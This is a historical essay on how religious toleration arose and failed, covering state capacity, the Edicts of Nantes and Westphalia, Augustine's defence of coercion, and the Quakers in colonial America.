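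Many of them still lived peacefully beside heretics, and because their objection was so strong, this was toleration in the full sense. Koyama cites local studies in which communities worked out their own "tactics of toleration", often against their rulers' wishes and without philosophers' help. Biberach's church timetable is one such arrangement, since people could leave the building by eight, as it required, without believing that the other church deserved equal respect.

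Modern Reformation offers some linguistic evidence that the practice of toleration came before the ideal. The *Oxford English Dictionary* records no use of "tolerance" for a programme of religious accommodation before 1765, whereas the older word "toleration" meant putting up with something. This evidence is weak, since Williams and his allies had already defended such a programme as "liberty of conscience".

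Kaplan's most surprising claim is that toleration declined from about 1550 to 1750. If he is right, the other accounts need some revision, because exhaustion should have made people more tolerant after 1648, and conviction should have done so as the books of Locke and Bayle spread. The claims are easier to reconcile if they are about different things. Arguments for toleration could multiply, and a few governments could relax their laws, while neighbours in many towns became less willing to tolerate one another.

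Local practice explains how religiously mixed towns kept the peace from day to day, even where the law forbade toleration, but it does not explain why the laws changed. Local people were also often the persecutors. Frankfurt temporarily expelled its Jews in 1614. In the 1760s the magistrates of Toulouse, whose attitudes were by then at odds with those of Paris, put the Protestant Jean Calas to death in a case that Voltaire made notorious. Voltaire thought the absolute monarchy was friendlier to religious freedom than the regional courts were.

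Felici and Imbruglia, in *A Cultural History of Tolerance* (2026), try to bring the practice and the ideas of toleration together. They describe everyday toleration as a result, perhaps unintended, of weariness and violence. People always feared that the authorities might suddenly end it. The ideal developed separately, among heretics and their defenders. Felici and Imbruglia argue that neither was enough to make anyone secure. Security required a new idea of the state, which thinkers from Hobbes to Rousseau worked out. In it, political authority no longer came from God, and citizens had rights against the state. They quote Mirabeau, who told the French National Assembly in August 1789 that even the word "tolerance" seemed to him tyrannical, because an authority that can tolerate can also choose not to. Forst objects to the permission conception for much the same reason.

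### Rulers who could do without a single church

Johnson and Koyama also emphasize the state, but they are more interested in rulers' needs than in philosophers' advice. Medieval states were weak. They raised little tax, often left the collecting to private contractors, and relied on local notables to keep order. Religion helped rulers win obedience with few resources. The church declared the ruler's power legitimate, and in return the ruler enforced the church's doctrine. Such states lacked the officials to apply general rules, which are the same for everyone, so they governed through what Johnson and Koyama call identity rules, which treat people differently according to their religion or rank.

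Under identity rules, a minority could hope for conditional toleration, which a ruler grants to particular groups and can withdraw at will. Around 1600 the Jews of Frankfurt had to live in one street, a quarter of a mile long and twelve feet wide. They could not leave it at night or on Sundays, and they had to wear a yellow ring and take off their hats when a Christian demanded it. But they had their own laws and elected their own leaders. Their official numbers grew from 260 in 1543 to 2,700 in 1613, the year before they were expelled.

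Rubin (2019), in a review of Johnson and Koyama's book, explains why this kind of bargain was fragile. In good times Jews were useful to a ruler for trade and credit, but in a crisis he could seize their money, and persecuting them might also make him look like a better Christian. Johnson and Koyama use historical temperatures to test whether hardship led to persecution, since cold years meant bad harvests and rulers could not influence the weather. They estimate that without a fall in average temperature, the chance of a persecution would have been 50% lower. This supports the first half of their argument, that minorities in weak states were safe only while times were good.

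In the second half, the bargain breaks down. After the Reformation, no single church could speak for the whole population in much of northern Europe, so rulers could rely less on religion for support. Wars were also becoming more expensive. Rulers responded by building up tax offices and courts, which worked better with general rules. Liberalism was then, in the words of Cato Unbound's editors, "a luxury they could afford". A state that could tax and police everybody directly had less to gain from religious unity and more to lose by driving out taxpayers.

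On this account, a stronger central state could make toleration easier, which is a problem for the view that toleration needs a balance of power. Koyama's example from Prussia is Frederick William, the Great Elector, a Calvinist who ruled mostly Lutheran lands in the seventeenth century. The nobles and towns in his assemblies called toleration "a most injurious liberty" and demanded that Lutheranism alone should remain until the end of the world. He overrode them and eventually broke their opposition, and Catholics in Prussia and Cleves kept their legal rights. If his opponents had been strong enough to check him, there would have been less toleration. His motives are unclear. One historian whom Koyama quotes thinks he acted on principle, but Prussia also gained skilled immigrants, and as a Calvinist he had his own reasons for not wanting an all-Lutheran state.

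In a later case, the Habsburg emperor Joseph II gave Jews civic rights in his Edict of Toleration of 1782, although it was unpopular with the Christian majority. He abolished a special tax on Jews and the requirement that they wear distinctive dress. The writer Christian Wilhelm Dohm had persuaded him that Jews would be more useful to the state if they joined the rest of society, and the reforms that followed were intrusive. Jews had to attend secular schools and learn German, their courts lost powers, and in 1787 they had to take family names. Many Jews did not want these changes. Joseph ended much of the discrimination against Jews as individuals but gave them less freedom to live as a separate community.

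In the earlier sum, an actor holds back when its loss from resistance, *c*, plus the weight it gives to the other side's freedom exceeds its gain from suppression, *g*. The balance-of-power account treats *g* as fixed and focuses on *c*, but Johnson and Koyama argue that *g* can fall as a state grows stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak ruler who gives no weight to the minority's freedom expects to gain 10 from religious unity and lose 6 to resistance, so he persecutes. His stronger successor has better troops and would lose only 3 to resistance, but he needs unity less and would gain only 2 from it, so he leaves the minority alone.

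If resistance can then no longer hurt him, this successor persecutes too, unless he puts some weight on the minority's freedom. If he puts none on it, the minority is safe only if *g* is zero or negative, for example because its taxes and skills are worth more to him than uniformity. Power does not always lower *g*. Louis XIV was a strong king, but he still very much wanted one church, and he revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685.

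### Robinson's objections

The economist James Robinson, who studies how states develop, admired the argument but raised three objections in Cato Unbound's *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church*. He could see how a state that had freed itself from its church might allow toleration, but not why it would want to. He also thought English history was evidence against the argument. Henry VIII nationalised the church rather than abandoning the state's alliance with it. After the revolution of 1688, as England was creating the Bank of England and a modern tax system, its Bill of Rights declared a "popish prince" incompatible with the kingdom's safety and reserved the right to bear arms for Protestants. The Test Acts barred Catholics from public office and from Parliament, which did not admit them until 1829. Finally, he pointed to China, which has had powerful states and no organised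 church for them to bargain with, but no religious toleration.

Johnson and Koyama concede in their reply that strong states are necessary for religious freedom but not sufficient, since an autocrat such as Louis XIV can always reverse a policy. They say that England's national church failed to provide stability because a church broad enough for both Catholic sympathisers and radical Protestants satisfied neither. In their account, the political role of religion then declined gradually, and Britain was not liberal about religion before the nineteenth century. They argue that secular rulers in China had dominated religion from early on, so the conflict that pushed European rulers towards general rules never arose there. They do not claim to have a theory for the whole world.

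The reply on England still leaves a long delay between the growth of a strong state and Catholic emancipation. By Johnson and Koyama's own account, eighteenth-century England and the Netherlands had the highest taxes per head in Europe, so the English state was strong by their main measure for more than a century while it excluded Catholics. Koyama does have one good piece of evidence that institutions eventually mattered. In the 1660s and 1670s, Charles II favoured religious freedom but could do little to stop the imprisonment of Protestant dissenters or the execution of Catholics. In the 1820s, the king opposed Catholic emancipation but could not prevent it. Even so, a theory that allows for such a long delay is hard to test.

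The argument also risks being circular. Hans Eicholz, another participant in the debate, asked in Cato Unbound (2019) why a state that effectively enforces identity rules does not count as having "capacity" too. If capacity means the ability to enforce general rules, it's no surprise that capable states have them. Johnson and Koyama answer in *Competition Among States Wasn't Sufficient for Religious Liberty* (2019) that capacity differs from raw power and can be roughly measured by taxes per head. The Ottoman sultan could seize any subject's property, but around 1700 the Dutch Republic collected 26 times as much tax per person. They add that the states they have in mind were "constrained and limited", so their argument gives no reason to expect toleration from an unconstrained ruler.

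Robinson's *Religious and Other Freedoms* (2019) describes precolonial African societies in which people had to attach themselves to a powerful master for safety and had little liberty, except that they could worship as they liked. The Kuba kingdom in the Congo rainforest had three creator spirits, one of them adopted from the local Kete people. It did not force the Kete to worship Mboom, the spirit that the Kuba had probably brought with them when they migrated there. Robinson says that people judged religious practices mainly by whether they worked. If so, they had little objection to other people's worship, and their attitude was closer to indifference than to toleration. The example still shows that a weak state need not persecute if its legitimacy does not depend on a single creed.

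Rivalry between strong states better explains why they would want toleration. Prussia welcomed French Protestants partly to gain an advantage over other states. Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of France, protected Jewish merchants because he hoped they would help finance war with Spain, and Oliver Cromwell probably had similar reasons for readmitting Jews to England. Eicholz attributes religious freedom mainly to this competition, while Johnson and Koyama treat it as part of the same process that made states stronger. Either way, these rulers were secure against their own minorities but not against their neighbours, and they tolerated useful people partly because a rival would otherwise have benefited from them.

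## What became of religious truces in France and the Empire when power shifted

If fear of retaliation holds a truce together, the truce should fail soon after one side can no longer retaliate. France and the Holy Roman Empire both had written religious truces, and the balance of power later shifted in both. French Protestants lost their fortresses in the 1620s but kept the legal right to worship until 1685. In the Empire, a settlement of 1555 broke down, but its 1648 replacement lasted more than 150 years.

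### A truce with garrisons

Henri IV led the French Protestants, or Huguenots, until he became a Catholic in 1593. His Edict of Nantes of April 1598 let Protestants live anywhere in the kingdom without having to act against their conscience. They could worship publicly in towns where they had done so in 1596 and most of 1597, in one further place in each district, and on the estates of the greater nobles, but not at court or within five leagues of Paris. The edict opened public offices to them and gave them special courts, including one at Bordeaux with six Catholic and six Protestant councillors. They still had to pay tithes to the Catholic clergy and stop work on Catholic feast days.

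The military guarantee was in a separate royal warrant. For eight years, Protestants would keep nearly all the towns and castles they had held the previous August, so anyone who wanted to suppress Protestantism would first have to besiege these places. The king promised 180,000 écus a year for the garrisons and agreed to appoint only Protestant governors. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* counts 150 places of refuge, of which 51 were strongholds.

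This guarantee was legally the weakest part of the settlement. Henri called the edict "perpetual and irrevocable", and the parlements (high courts) registered it. History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598* explains that only the same procedure could repeal registered articles, whereas the king could withdraw the warrants at will. The warrant records that the Protestants had agreed not to press him for a more authentic form because they trusted his word. Their defence against a hostile king therefore depended on royal promises and money.

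*Establishing Toleration* (Dees 1999) analyses the situation as a game in which each side could fight, accept toleration as a truce, or accept it as a good in itself. In 1600 both sides preferred the truce to war because they expected Henri to punish whoever attacked first. They also preferred it to a deeper peace in which both valued toleration, because that would have meant giving up the hope of a France united in the true faith, and many on each side thought their salvation depended on that unity. Dees therefore denies that this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would want the deeper peace but lack assurance that the other would keep to it. Better institutions can sometimes supply that assurance, but they could not make these two sides want the deeper peace.

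In 1610 a Catholic fanatic murdered Henri, whose devoutly Catholic widow became regent. Protestants began to doubt that the crown would still punish attacks on them. If it would not, Catholics would do best to fight no matter what the Protestants did, and the Protestants' best reply was to strike first, which is Hobbes's problem of anticipation. Many Protestants joined a revolt of nobles in 1614. When the young Louis XIII marched into the largely Protestant principality of Béarn in 1620 to assert the rights of Catholics there, Protestants took it as the start of a general attack and rebelled.

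The Huguenots lost their war against the French crown. La Rochelle, their main stronghold, fell to Cardinal Richelieu's army in 1628. The Peace of Alès in 1629 ended their right to hold fortified towns with their own troops, but it confirmed the Edict of Nantes's basic terms on religion.

The fortresses had made the Protestants harder to attack, but had also given the crown a reason to attack them. Infoplease's *Nantes, Edict of* describes the fortresses as making French Protestantism "a virtual state within a state", which did not fit with Richelieu's plans for a centralised monarchy. Contrary to what a simple theory of deterrence would predict, the crown went to war with the Protestants while they were armed and, after disarming them, let them worship for another two generations.

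### Fifty-six years without fortresses

After 1629 the Protestants could do the crown little harm, so it must have had other reasons for leaving their worship legal. Dees thinks their safety depended on whether the government needed their support to maintain its alliances with Protestant countries. Richelieu's views probably helped too. According to a biographer whom Koyama quotes, he hated the Huguenots as heretics and wanted them back in the Catholic Church, but he opposed using force and would leave them alone as long as they were loyal. Toleration was thus conditional on loyalty, which even an unarmed minority could offer.

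The Huguenots refused to take advantage of the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1652, yet few Catholics believed they had given up their designs on the government. They kept their reputation as rebels and republicans, and the English Puritans' execution of Charles I in 1649 seemed to confirm it.

Louis XIV turned against the Protestants in stages. From 1665 he issued a series of edicts interpreting the Edict of Nantes as narrowly as possible. Its precise terms made this easier. For example, it allowed Protestants to worship in towns where they had done so publicly in 1596, so a hostile official could ask them to prove it. In the 1670s Louis began a systematic campaign to force conversions, which Dees attributes to his wish to improve his standing with Catholics in France and abroad. In October 1685 he revoked the edict. According to the Musée protestant, he banned Protestant worship,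 banished the pastors and forbade other Protestants to emigrate. Some left anyway, but others stayed, and the Calas case came some eighty years later. Dees thinks France achieved the kind of toleration England had only after the Revolution.

The dates suggest that toleration outlived its armed guarantee and ended because a particular king chose to end it. The edict was in force for 31 years with the garrisons and for 56 years without them. Richelieu could probably have banned Protestant worship in 1629, when he had just defeated the Protestants, but he did not. Another reading is that toleration was doomed once the guarantee had gone. Dees gives the best argument for this, although he puts more weight on the two sides' aims than on the garrisons. He argues that both sides still wanted to win, so living under the truce did nothing to make them value it, and it could last only while it was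 convenient. If this reading means only that toleration had to end sooner or later, it would fit almost any delay.

The two readings are closer than they look. Suppose an unarmed minority faces a 2% chance each year, a number invented for illustration, that its ruler will decide to suppress it. Its freedom then has about a one in three chance of lasting 56 years and about a one in eight chance of lasting a century. Each king could have chosen differently, but the minority's long-term prospects were still poor.

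In terms of the earlier sum, the crown's expected loss from resistance fell in 1629, but its gain from suppression remained too small until Louis XIV saw some advantage in it. Losing the fortresses left French Protestants with no means of stopping a king who wanted a revocation, though it did not cause the revocation. It is doubtful that the fortresses would have stopped Louis XIV, since they had not stopped his father.

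### The gaps in the Peace of Augsburg

The Holy Roman Empire consisted of about 300 territories under an emperor with limited powers. Their princes and city governments, known as the estates, met in an assembly called the Imperial Diet. In 1555, after two wars, they agreed on the Peace of Augsburg. It let rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave.

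The text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* has several gaps. It excluded every other faith, including Calvinism. It protected Lutherans who had already taken over church property, but not if the clergy had still held that property in 1552. The two sides could not agree what should happen if a Catholic bishop who also ruled a territory became a Lutheran, so Ferdinand, the emperor's brother, decreed that such a bishop must give up his office and its income. The peace was also provisional, lasting only until the churches reunited.

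These gaps did little harm while the religious map stayed the same. But the two sides had not agreed how the peace applied to later conversions and seizures, so each could interpret it in its own favour when it was strong. In 1629, the year of the Peace of Alès, the emperor was winning the Thirty Years' War and issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552.

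Catholics could also use the law against Protestants without winning a war, because they had a majority in the Diet. In 1530 that majority had defined any religious reform as a breach of the public peace. The Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede", a German research centre, notes that this exposed Protestant estates to prosecution. A majority could pass a law, have the imperial courts apply it, and call on the emperor to enforce the judgment.

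### Keeping a majority from using its votes

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in 1648, created obstacles to each of these steps. The main ones are in the Treaty of Osnabrück, which German History in Documents and Images provides in English.

The Peace of Westphalia removed many religious questions from dispute. Whoever had held church property on 1 January 1624 would keep it, and subjects who had practised their religion at any time that year could continue to do so. To decide who owned a monastery, a court now had to find out who had been living there on a particular day, not which church was the true one. Later victories and conversions made no difference. Duhamelle, in a review of Fuchs's *Ein "Medium zum Frieden"*, calls this rule the cornerstone of the peace.

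Choosing the date was a matter of power. A treaty of 1635 had used November 1627, by which time Catholic armies had won back a good deal of territory. The negotiators of 1648 settled on 1624 because all sides could accept it without losing face. This benefited Biberach's Protestants, because the Catholics did not force them out of the parish church until 1628.

People without a right to worship dating from 1624 got fewer protections. If their faith differed from their ruler's, they could pray at home, attend services in a neighbouring territory and send their children to schools of their own faith. The treaty also barred guilds and hospitals from excluding them. But a ruler could tell them to emigrate, with three years' notice.

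For disputes that did reach the Diet, the treaty ruled out majority votes whenever the estates divided by religion. Instead, the Diet split into a Catholic body and a Protestant body, which debated separately and then negotiated with each other. If they could not agree, the existing law stood, so each side had a veto even if it had fewer votes.

A majority in the Diet might still have got its way through biased judges. Schmidt, in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*, reports that the Imperial Chamber Court therefore had 26 judges nominated by the emperor and the Catholic estates and 24 by the Protestants. Biberach and three other mixed cities had to divide their public offices equally. In Biberach, parity gave the Catholics far more offices than their numbers would have won, but it ended their control of the council. Times Higher Education's *Enduring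 efforts to embrace dissenters* (2007), a review of Kaplan's *Divided by Faith*, mentions a large clock in the shared church with one face towards the choir and one towards the nave, so that neither congregation could overrun by mistake.

No single ruler could withdraw these terms the way the French king could withdraw his warrants. Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) explains that the treaty became part of the Empire's constitution in 1654 and that its parties had to defend every article "against anyone, without distinction of religion". On paper, Catholic princes had to help Protestants against a Catholic who broke the treaty. This resembles Weingast's pact between groups that dislike each other. But the treaty gave nothing to people outside the bargain, since it said the Empire would tolerate no religion except Catholicism, Lutheranism and Calvinism.

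### Converted rulers and a rising Prussia

Under the rules of 1555, a prince who changed his religion could make his subjects change theirs. The treaty of 1648 took this power away. The new rule held in 1697, when the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic and Saxony, the birthplace of the Reformation, stayed Lutheran. The elector even kept his post as director of the Protestant body in the Diet, though in practice a Protestant branch of his family did the work.

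The Palatinate, on the Rhine, was more troubled. In 1719 its Catholic elector was in conflict with his Calvinist subjects over their catechism and other matters, and Protestant states sided with the Calvinists. *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (2016), a study of how courts and diplomacy handled the dispute, cites a report that Prussia closed the Catholic church at Minden. Each side could thus retaliate against the other's fellow believers living under its rule. The treaty's rules did not prevent the crisis, but the threat of reprisals probably helped contain it. The wider quarrel between the emperor and Prussia ended in 1728 with an alliance.

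The settlement of 1648 did not hold everywhere. The Peace of Ryswick, which ended a war with Louis XIV in 1697, included a clause that breached it in the Catholics' favour. The Habsburgs had also exempted most of their own lands from the reference year, and had to tolerate Protestants only in Silesia and Lower Austria. For years they had wanted to stop thousands of Viennese Protestants from walking out of the city every Sunday to worship at a nearby castle. According to the Times Higher Education review, they stopped them once they had the legal and military means.

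The veto in the Diet had a different weakness, because the treaty did not settle who could decide that a dispute was religious. By the middle of the eighteenth century the king of Prussia controlled enough territories to hold most of the votes in the Protestant body. Frederick the Great used the threat of separate deliberation against the Habsburgs in disputes that had little to do with religion, so a device meant to protect the weaker side now served one of the strongest states in the Empire. The veto could paralyse the Diet, but it could not impose a religion on anyone. Schmidt adds that the estates rarely went through the full procedure, and usually compromised beforehand or dropped the matter.

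### Why the comparison is hard to read

The Empire's rules very likely helped its peace last longer than France's, since they defined what counted as a violation and left converted rulers with less to gain. But Protestants also had more military power in the Empire. After 1629 French Protestants were unarmed subjects of one king, while German Protestants had princes of their own, including the rulers of Prussia and Hanover, and allies abroad. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the armies.

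A minority does not always lose its freedom as soon as it loses its weapons, as happened in France, where Protestants were disarmed but could still worship. A ruler's change of faith also need not change the religion of his subjects, since Saxony stayed Lutheran under a Catholic elector. Neither case is good evidence about whether anyone had come to value toleration for its own sake, because Richelieu needed Protestant allies and the elector had a Lutheran country to govern.

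The rules of 1648 were also never tested by an emperor who could defeat all the Protestant powers at once. Ferdinand II came closest to that position in 1629, and he used his advantage to take back church land. But he was acting under the rules of 1555, which left him room to claim the law was on his side.

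## Persecuted minorities that gained power

A persecuted group that later gains power is a better test of principle than Richelieu or the Elector of Saxony. Such a group has usually argued for toleration while it was weak, so we can compare its later conduct with those arguments. The best-known case is the Christian church. Roman emperors tried to destroy it until 311, and by the end of that century it was helping them suppress other religions.

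### What Christians asked for

Around 212 the North African writer Tertullian sent a letter to Scapula, a governor who was persecuting Christians. In the English version that the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter publishes, he calls it "a fundamental human right" for everyone to worship according to his own convictions. He argued that one person's religion neither harms nor helps another, and that forced worship is worthless because no god could want offerings from the unwilling.

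A century later Lactantius, in *The Divine Institutes*, relied mainly on the second reason. He had lived through the persecution that the emperor Diocletian began in 303, and he challenged the pagan priests to argue openly, since "religion cannot be imposed by force". If the worshipper's mind is unwilling, he thought, there is no religion left to defend. He scorned persecutors who said they were torturing people for their own good.

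Both men thought the pagan gods were demons, yet at least in writing, they wanted religious freedom for everyone.

The law soon gave them most of this. Galerius and Constantine's *Edicts of Toleration 311/313 AD* contains two quite different grants. In 311 the emperor Galerius, whose persecution had failed, let Christians exist again "provided they do nothing contrary to good order", and told them to pray for him. In 313 Constantine and his pagan co-emperor Licinius allowed Christians "and others" to follow whatever religion each preferred. Prud'homme (2023), in *The Origins of Coercion in Late Antiquity*, regards the second grant as a statement of permanent principle that owed a good deal to Lactantius, who tutored Constantine's son. The emperors also had more worldly reasons. They wanted the favour of whatever god was in heaven, and they mention "the peace of our times".

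### How the emperors changed course

Toleration of pagans lasted, with interruptions, for about two generations. Constantius II banned sacrifice on pain of death in 356, though the ban probably took effect only in some eastern cities. Jovian restored general freedom of worship in 364. Christians who broke away from the main church were treated worse, since Constantine himself confiscated the property of some of them.

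The main change came under Theodosius I. In February 380 he ordered everyone in the empire to hold the faith in the Trinity that the bishops of Rome and Alexandria taught, according to the chart in *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion AD, 364-395*. In January 381 he ordered heretics out of the churches and the cities. In November 392 Theodosius and his son Arcadius banned every pagan rite, including burning incense before an image and tying ribbons to a tree (*Codex Theodosianus XVI.10.12*). The fine for sacrificing was twenty-five pounds of gold. Officials often failed to enforce such laws, but the laws were far from what Tertullian had asked for. The historian Paula Fredriksen, quoted in the magazine *America* (2001), says that the empire persecuted more Christians after Constantine's conversion than before it.

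Prud'homme agrees with many historians that religious zeal played a part in this, but thinks they have underrated fear. Licinius went back on the agreement of 313 and executed several bishops. Constantius used force against the Nicene Christians, who held that Christ was fully God, on behalf of the Arians, who denied it. Then Julian, a former Christian who ruled from 361 to 363, barred Christians from teaching and tried to force them out of public office. Nothing in the Roman system could stop a determined emperor from doing the same again. This is Hobbes's problem of anticipation inside a single state. If whoever controls the government can crush everyone else, each group has a reason to take control and keep its rivals from doing so.

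The timing only partly supports this. The law of 392 came eleven weeks after a usurper backed by a pagan general took power in the West. But in 391 Theodosius had already banned sacrifices in Rome and closed temples there and in Egypt. Prud'homme also says Theodosius largely upheld religious freedom for most of his reign, which is hard to reconcile with the laws of 380 and 381.

Coercion also did not ease once the church was safe, and it was severe under Justinian in the sixth century. Prud'homme replies that persecution becomes a habit, and that the church had become a large bureaucracy with its own momentum. That is plausible, but it means fear explains only how coercion starts, and it gives no reason to expect coercion to stop when the fear does.

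The Christians who pleaded for toleration and those who later refused it were largely different people. Prud'homme cites an estimate by the sociologist Rodney Stark that Christians made up about 57% of the empire by the 360s. Stark's figure for the year 300 is only about a tenth. Most Christians under Theodosius therefore came from families that had converted after the persecutions, when being a Christian had become safe and often useful.

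### Augustine's reasons

Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, changed his mind and explained why. His opponents were the Donatists, who had split from the Catholic church in a quarrel over clergy who complied with the authorities during Diocletian's persecution. Armed bands linked to the Donatists attacked Catholics, and the emperors responded with fines and exile.

In *Letter 93*, written in 408, Augustine recalls that he once thought Catholics should "fight only by arguments" because he worried that force would only fill the church with people pretending to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind by pointing to results such as those in his home town, which had been wholly Donatist, had become Catholic out of fear of the imperial laws, and now detested Donatism.

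Augustine thought the laws gave several kinds of Donatists a reason to think again. Some already agreed with the Catholics but were afraid of what other Donatists would do to them. Others stayed out of habit, had never bothered to look into the question, or believed false rumours about what Catholics put on their altars. Augustine did not believe that fear was enough, and he said that frightening people without teaching them might be inexcusable tyranny. But he thought that teaching alone would seldom break an old habit.

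After Augustine decided that coercion worked, he argued that it was also kind. He said that someone who ties down a delirious man is acting as his friend, however much the man resents it. He also cited Christ's parable in which a host tells his servant to "compel them to come in". He concluded that coercion should be judged by whether it forces people towards something good or something bad. When his correspondent objected that the apostles never asked kings to act against the church's enemies, Augustine agreed, but replied that the kings of that time had not been Christians.

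Wolfson, in *Toleration, for God's Sake*, a review of Zagorin's history, says that Augustine was prepared to justify killing heretics. In this letter Augustine defends only exile and fines for them, though he mentions with approval that the penalty for pagan sacrifice was death. In another letter of the same year, which Prud'homme quotes, he wonders whether coercion has made matters worse.

Augustine's evidence was weaker than he thought. The converts who thanked God for the laws would have faced punishment if they had returned to Donatism, so the pretended Catholics he had once worried about would have thanked God too.

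The change shows a weakness in Lactantius's plea. It was general in scope, but it depended on the factual claim that force cannot produce real religion. Once Augustine believed that force could help produce it, the plea lost its main support. An actor can also be more dangerous to the people it dominates because it cares a great deal about them. Augustine cared much more about the Donatists' salvation than about their freedom, which raised the gain he expected from suppressing them (*g* in the earlier sum).

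Augustine also argued that a minority's gentleness may only show that it lacks power. He told Vincentius, who led a small, peaceful group that had broken away from the Donatists, "I think that power, not will is wanting to you", and added that nobody calls a wild beast gentle because it has no teeth or claws. He preferred to judge people by what they had done when they had the chance. The Donatists had been the first to take the quarrel to Constantine, and they had used the authorities against their own breakaway groups, including the one Vincentius now led. This is a good test, and by the same test Tertullian's plea was no evidence of how Catholics would treat Donatists.

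### Massachusetts and the Quakers

The Puritans who founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630 had never asked for general toleration, although they have a reputation for the same hypocrisy. They left England when its bishops were putting pressure on ministers who would not follow the official ceremonies, and within thirty years they were hanging people for their religion. But they had wanted only the freedom to worship correctly, and they were open about it. Nathaniel Ward, who drafted the colony's first code of laws, wrote in 1647 that religious enthusiasts had "free Liberty to keep away from us". John Cotton, a leading Boston minister, held that it was wrong to persecute anyone for the truth, but that a man who persisted in a serious error after proper warning could be punished for sinning against his own conscience.

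The first Quakers reached Boston in 1656. They believed that God guided each person by an inner light, so they saw no need for ordained ministers, and they spoke out loudly against them in other congregations' churches. The colony jailed them, burned their books and shipped them out, but they came back. A law of 1656 had them whipped, and in 1657 the colony added cropping of the ears and, for a third offence, boring through the tongue with a hot iron. In 1658 the deputies voted, by a majority of one, to make returning from banishment a capital crime.

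The colony hanged William Robinson and Marmaduke Stephenson in October 1659. Mary Dyer stood on the gallows with them and was reprieved at the last moment, but she returned the next spring and was hanged in June 1660. William Leddra was hanged in March 1661. The authorities said they had wanted to keep the Quakers out, not kill them, and that all four had come back knowing the penalty.

Two months after Leddra's death, the colony largely replaced hanging with whipping Quakers from town to town behind a cart. That autumn Charles II ordered the colony to stop punishing them and to send any accused Quakers to England for trial. The hangings had divided the colonists, who also had reason to worry about a king who could take away their charter, and either may explain the retreat.

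### Rhode Island and Pennsylvania

Massachusetts banished Roger Williams in 1635, partly because he denied that magistrates could punish religious offences. He founded Providence the next year, and its settlers agreed to obey the majority "only in civil things". The colony of Rhode Island grew out of this settlement. In 1657 its stronger neighbours demanded that it expel the Quakers. Rhode Island replied that it had no law for punishing what people said about God, and that Quakers seemed to lose interest in places where nobody persecuted them. It still refused to expel them when the neighbours hinted that they would cut off its trade.

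Williams detested Quaker teaching. In 1672 he debated it in public for three days in Newport, in a colony whose governor was by then a Quaker. Despite his strong objections, he left the Quakers alone, and those in office did the same for him, so both sides practiced toleration in the full sense.

Rhode Island's toleration had limits. Williams thought that moderately punishing Quakers for incivility, such as refusing the usual marks of respect, would not count as persecution. By 1719 the colony's printed laws limited full citizenship to non-Catholic Christians, and in 1762 its highest court refused to naturalise two Jewish merchants.

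William Penn had been in prison several times for his Quaker beliefs, and in 1670 he published a defence of liberty of conscience from Newgate gaol. After he received Pennsylvania from Charles II in 1681, its laws protected anyone who believed in one God from being punished for his religion or made to attend worship. Catholics were celebrating Mass openly in Philadelphia by the 1730s, when it was still illegal in England. Quakers dominated the assembly until 1756, long after they had become a minority of the population.

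Pennsylvania's protection did not extend to atheists, and only Christians could hold office. The laws banned plays, cards and dice. The Quakers also handled dissent within their own ranks badly. A rival version of Quakerism threatened them more than Catholics did, and when the preacher George Keith led a breakaway group in 1692, Quaker magistrates seized his printer's press and fined Keith for insulting one of them.

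Penn's motives were mixed, since he had land to sell and toleration attracted buyers. Evan Haefeli, in The Immanent Frame's *The problem with the history of toleration*, adds that arguments for general liberty usually suited the groups that made them. Many Baptists had given up hope of converting everyone, and early Quakers were sure they would win any free debate. Such groups lose little by leaving others alone, which makes their sincerity harder to measure but also gives them a reason for restraint that remains after they win power.

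### Old arguments and new fears

| Group | What it argued while weak | What it feared in power | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians in the Roman Empire | Liberty for everyone, because forced worship is worthless | Another hostile emperor | Mostly tolerated pagans at first, then coerced pagans and heretics |
| Massachusetts Puritans | Liberty for true worship | Religious disorder, God's anger, loss of the charter | Coerced from the start |
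| Rhode Island settlers | Liberty for everyone | Stronger neighbours | Tolerated, with later exclusions |
| Pennsylvania Quakers | Liberty for all who believe in God | The crown, and splits among Quakers | Tolerated, with lapses |

The arguments a group made while weak predict the conduct of the three colonies well, but not that of the Christians after two generations and many converts. Fear predicts conduct less well because it can lead to either coercion or toleration. It seems to have helped turn the Romans towards coercion, and it may have helped stop the hangings in Massachusetts. Rhode Island was the most exposed of the four, and giving in would have made it safer, so its refusal is the best evidence here that some people will give up some safety for toleration. The sacrifice was moderate, though, and no sect was strong enough to rule Rhode Island alone.

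These four cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are all famous. Persecuted minorities that become persecutors make better stories than those that do not. Mary Dyer's hanging is commemorated by a statue outside the Massachusetts State House, while hardly anybody remembers that Quaker governors of Rhode Island did not persecute the Baptists. Minorities that gained power and left their neighbours alone are probably more common than the well-known examples suggest, though nobody has counted them.

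### Does suffering make people more tolerant?

Modern surveys can compare people who suffered with otherwise similar people who did not. Wayne and Zhukov, in *Never Again* (2022), surveyed American Jews, including hundreds of Holocaust survivors and their descendants, along with non-Jewish Americans, and asked about admitting Syrian refugees. Survivors might sympathise with people fleeing violence, or they might be quicker to see danger, especially as some Jewish organisations had warned of antisemitism among the refugees.

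Survivors were much more supportive than any other group. Descendants came next, particularly those who grew up in homes where people often talked about the Holocaust. Family background before the war, education, income and party did not fully explain the differences. Wayne and Zhukov randomly assigned people to read an interpretation of "never again" that stressed either protecting Jews or protecting all victims. Which interpretation they read affected the views of non-Jews and of Jews without survivor relatives, but not those of survivors or descendants.

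The study compares people whose histories differed in many ways, so it cannot prove that suffering caused the sympathy. Supporting refugees is also easier than tolerating a rival one could suppress.

Most of the other research links victimhood to hostility towards other groups. *From Threat to Challenge*, a review of research on historical trauma, reports that only a small minority of studies find that victimised groups become more helpful to others, and often only under certain conditions. *Victimhood and Social Prejudice* argues that seeing one's nation as a victim of history encourages prejudice against Jews. In Israel, having relatives who suffered in the Holocaust predicts little about a person's attitudes to other groups, while believing that Jews as a people have been history's victims predicts more.

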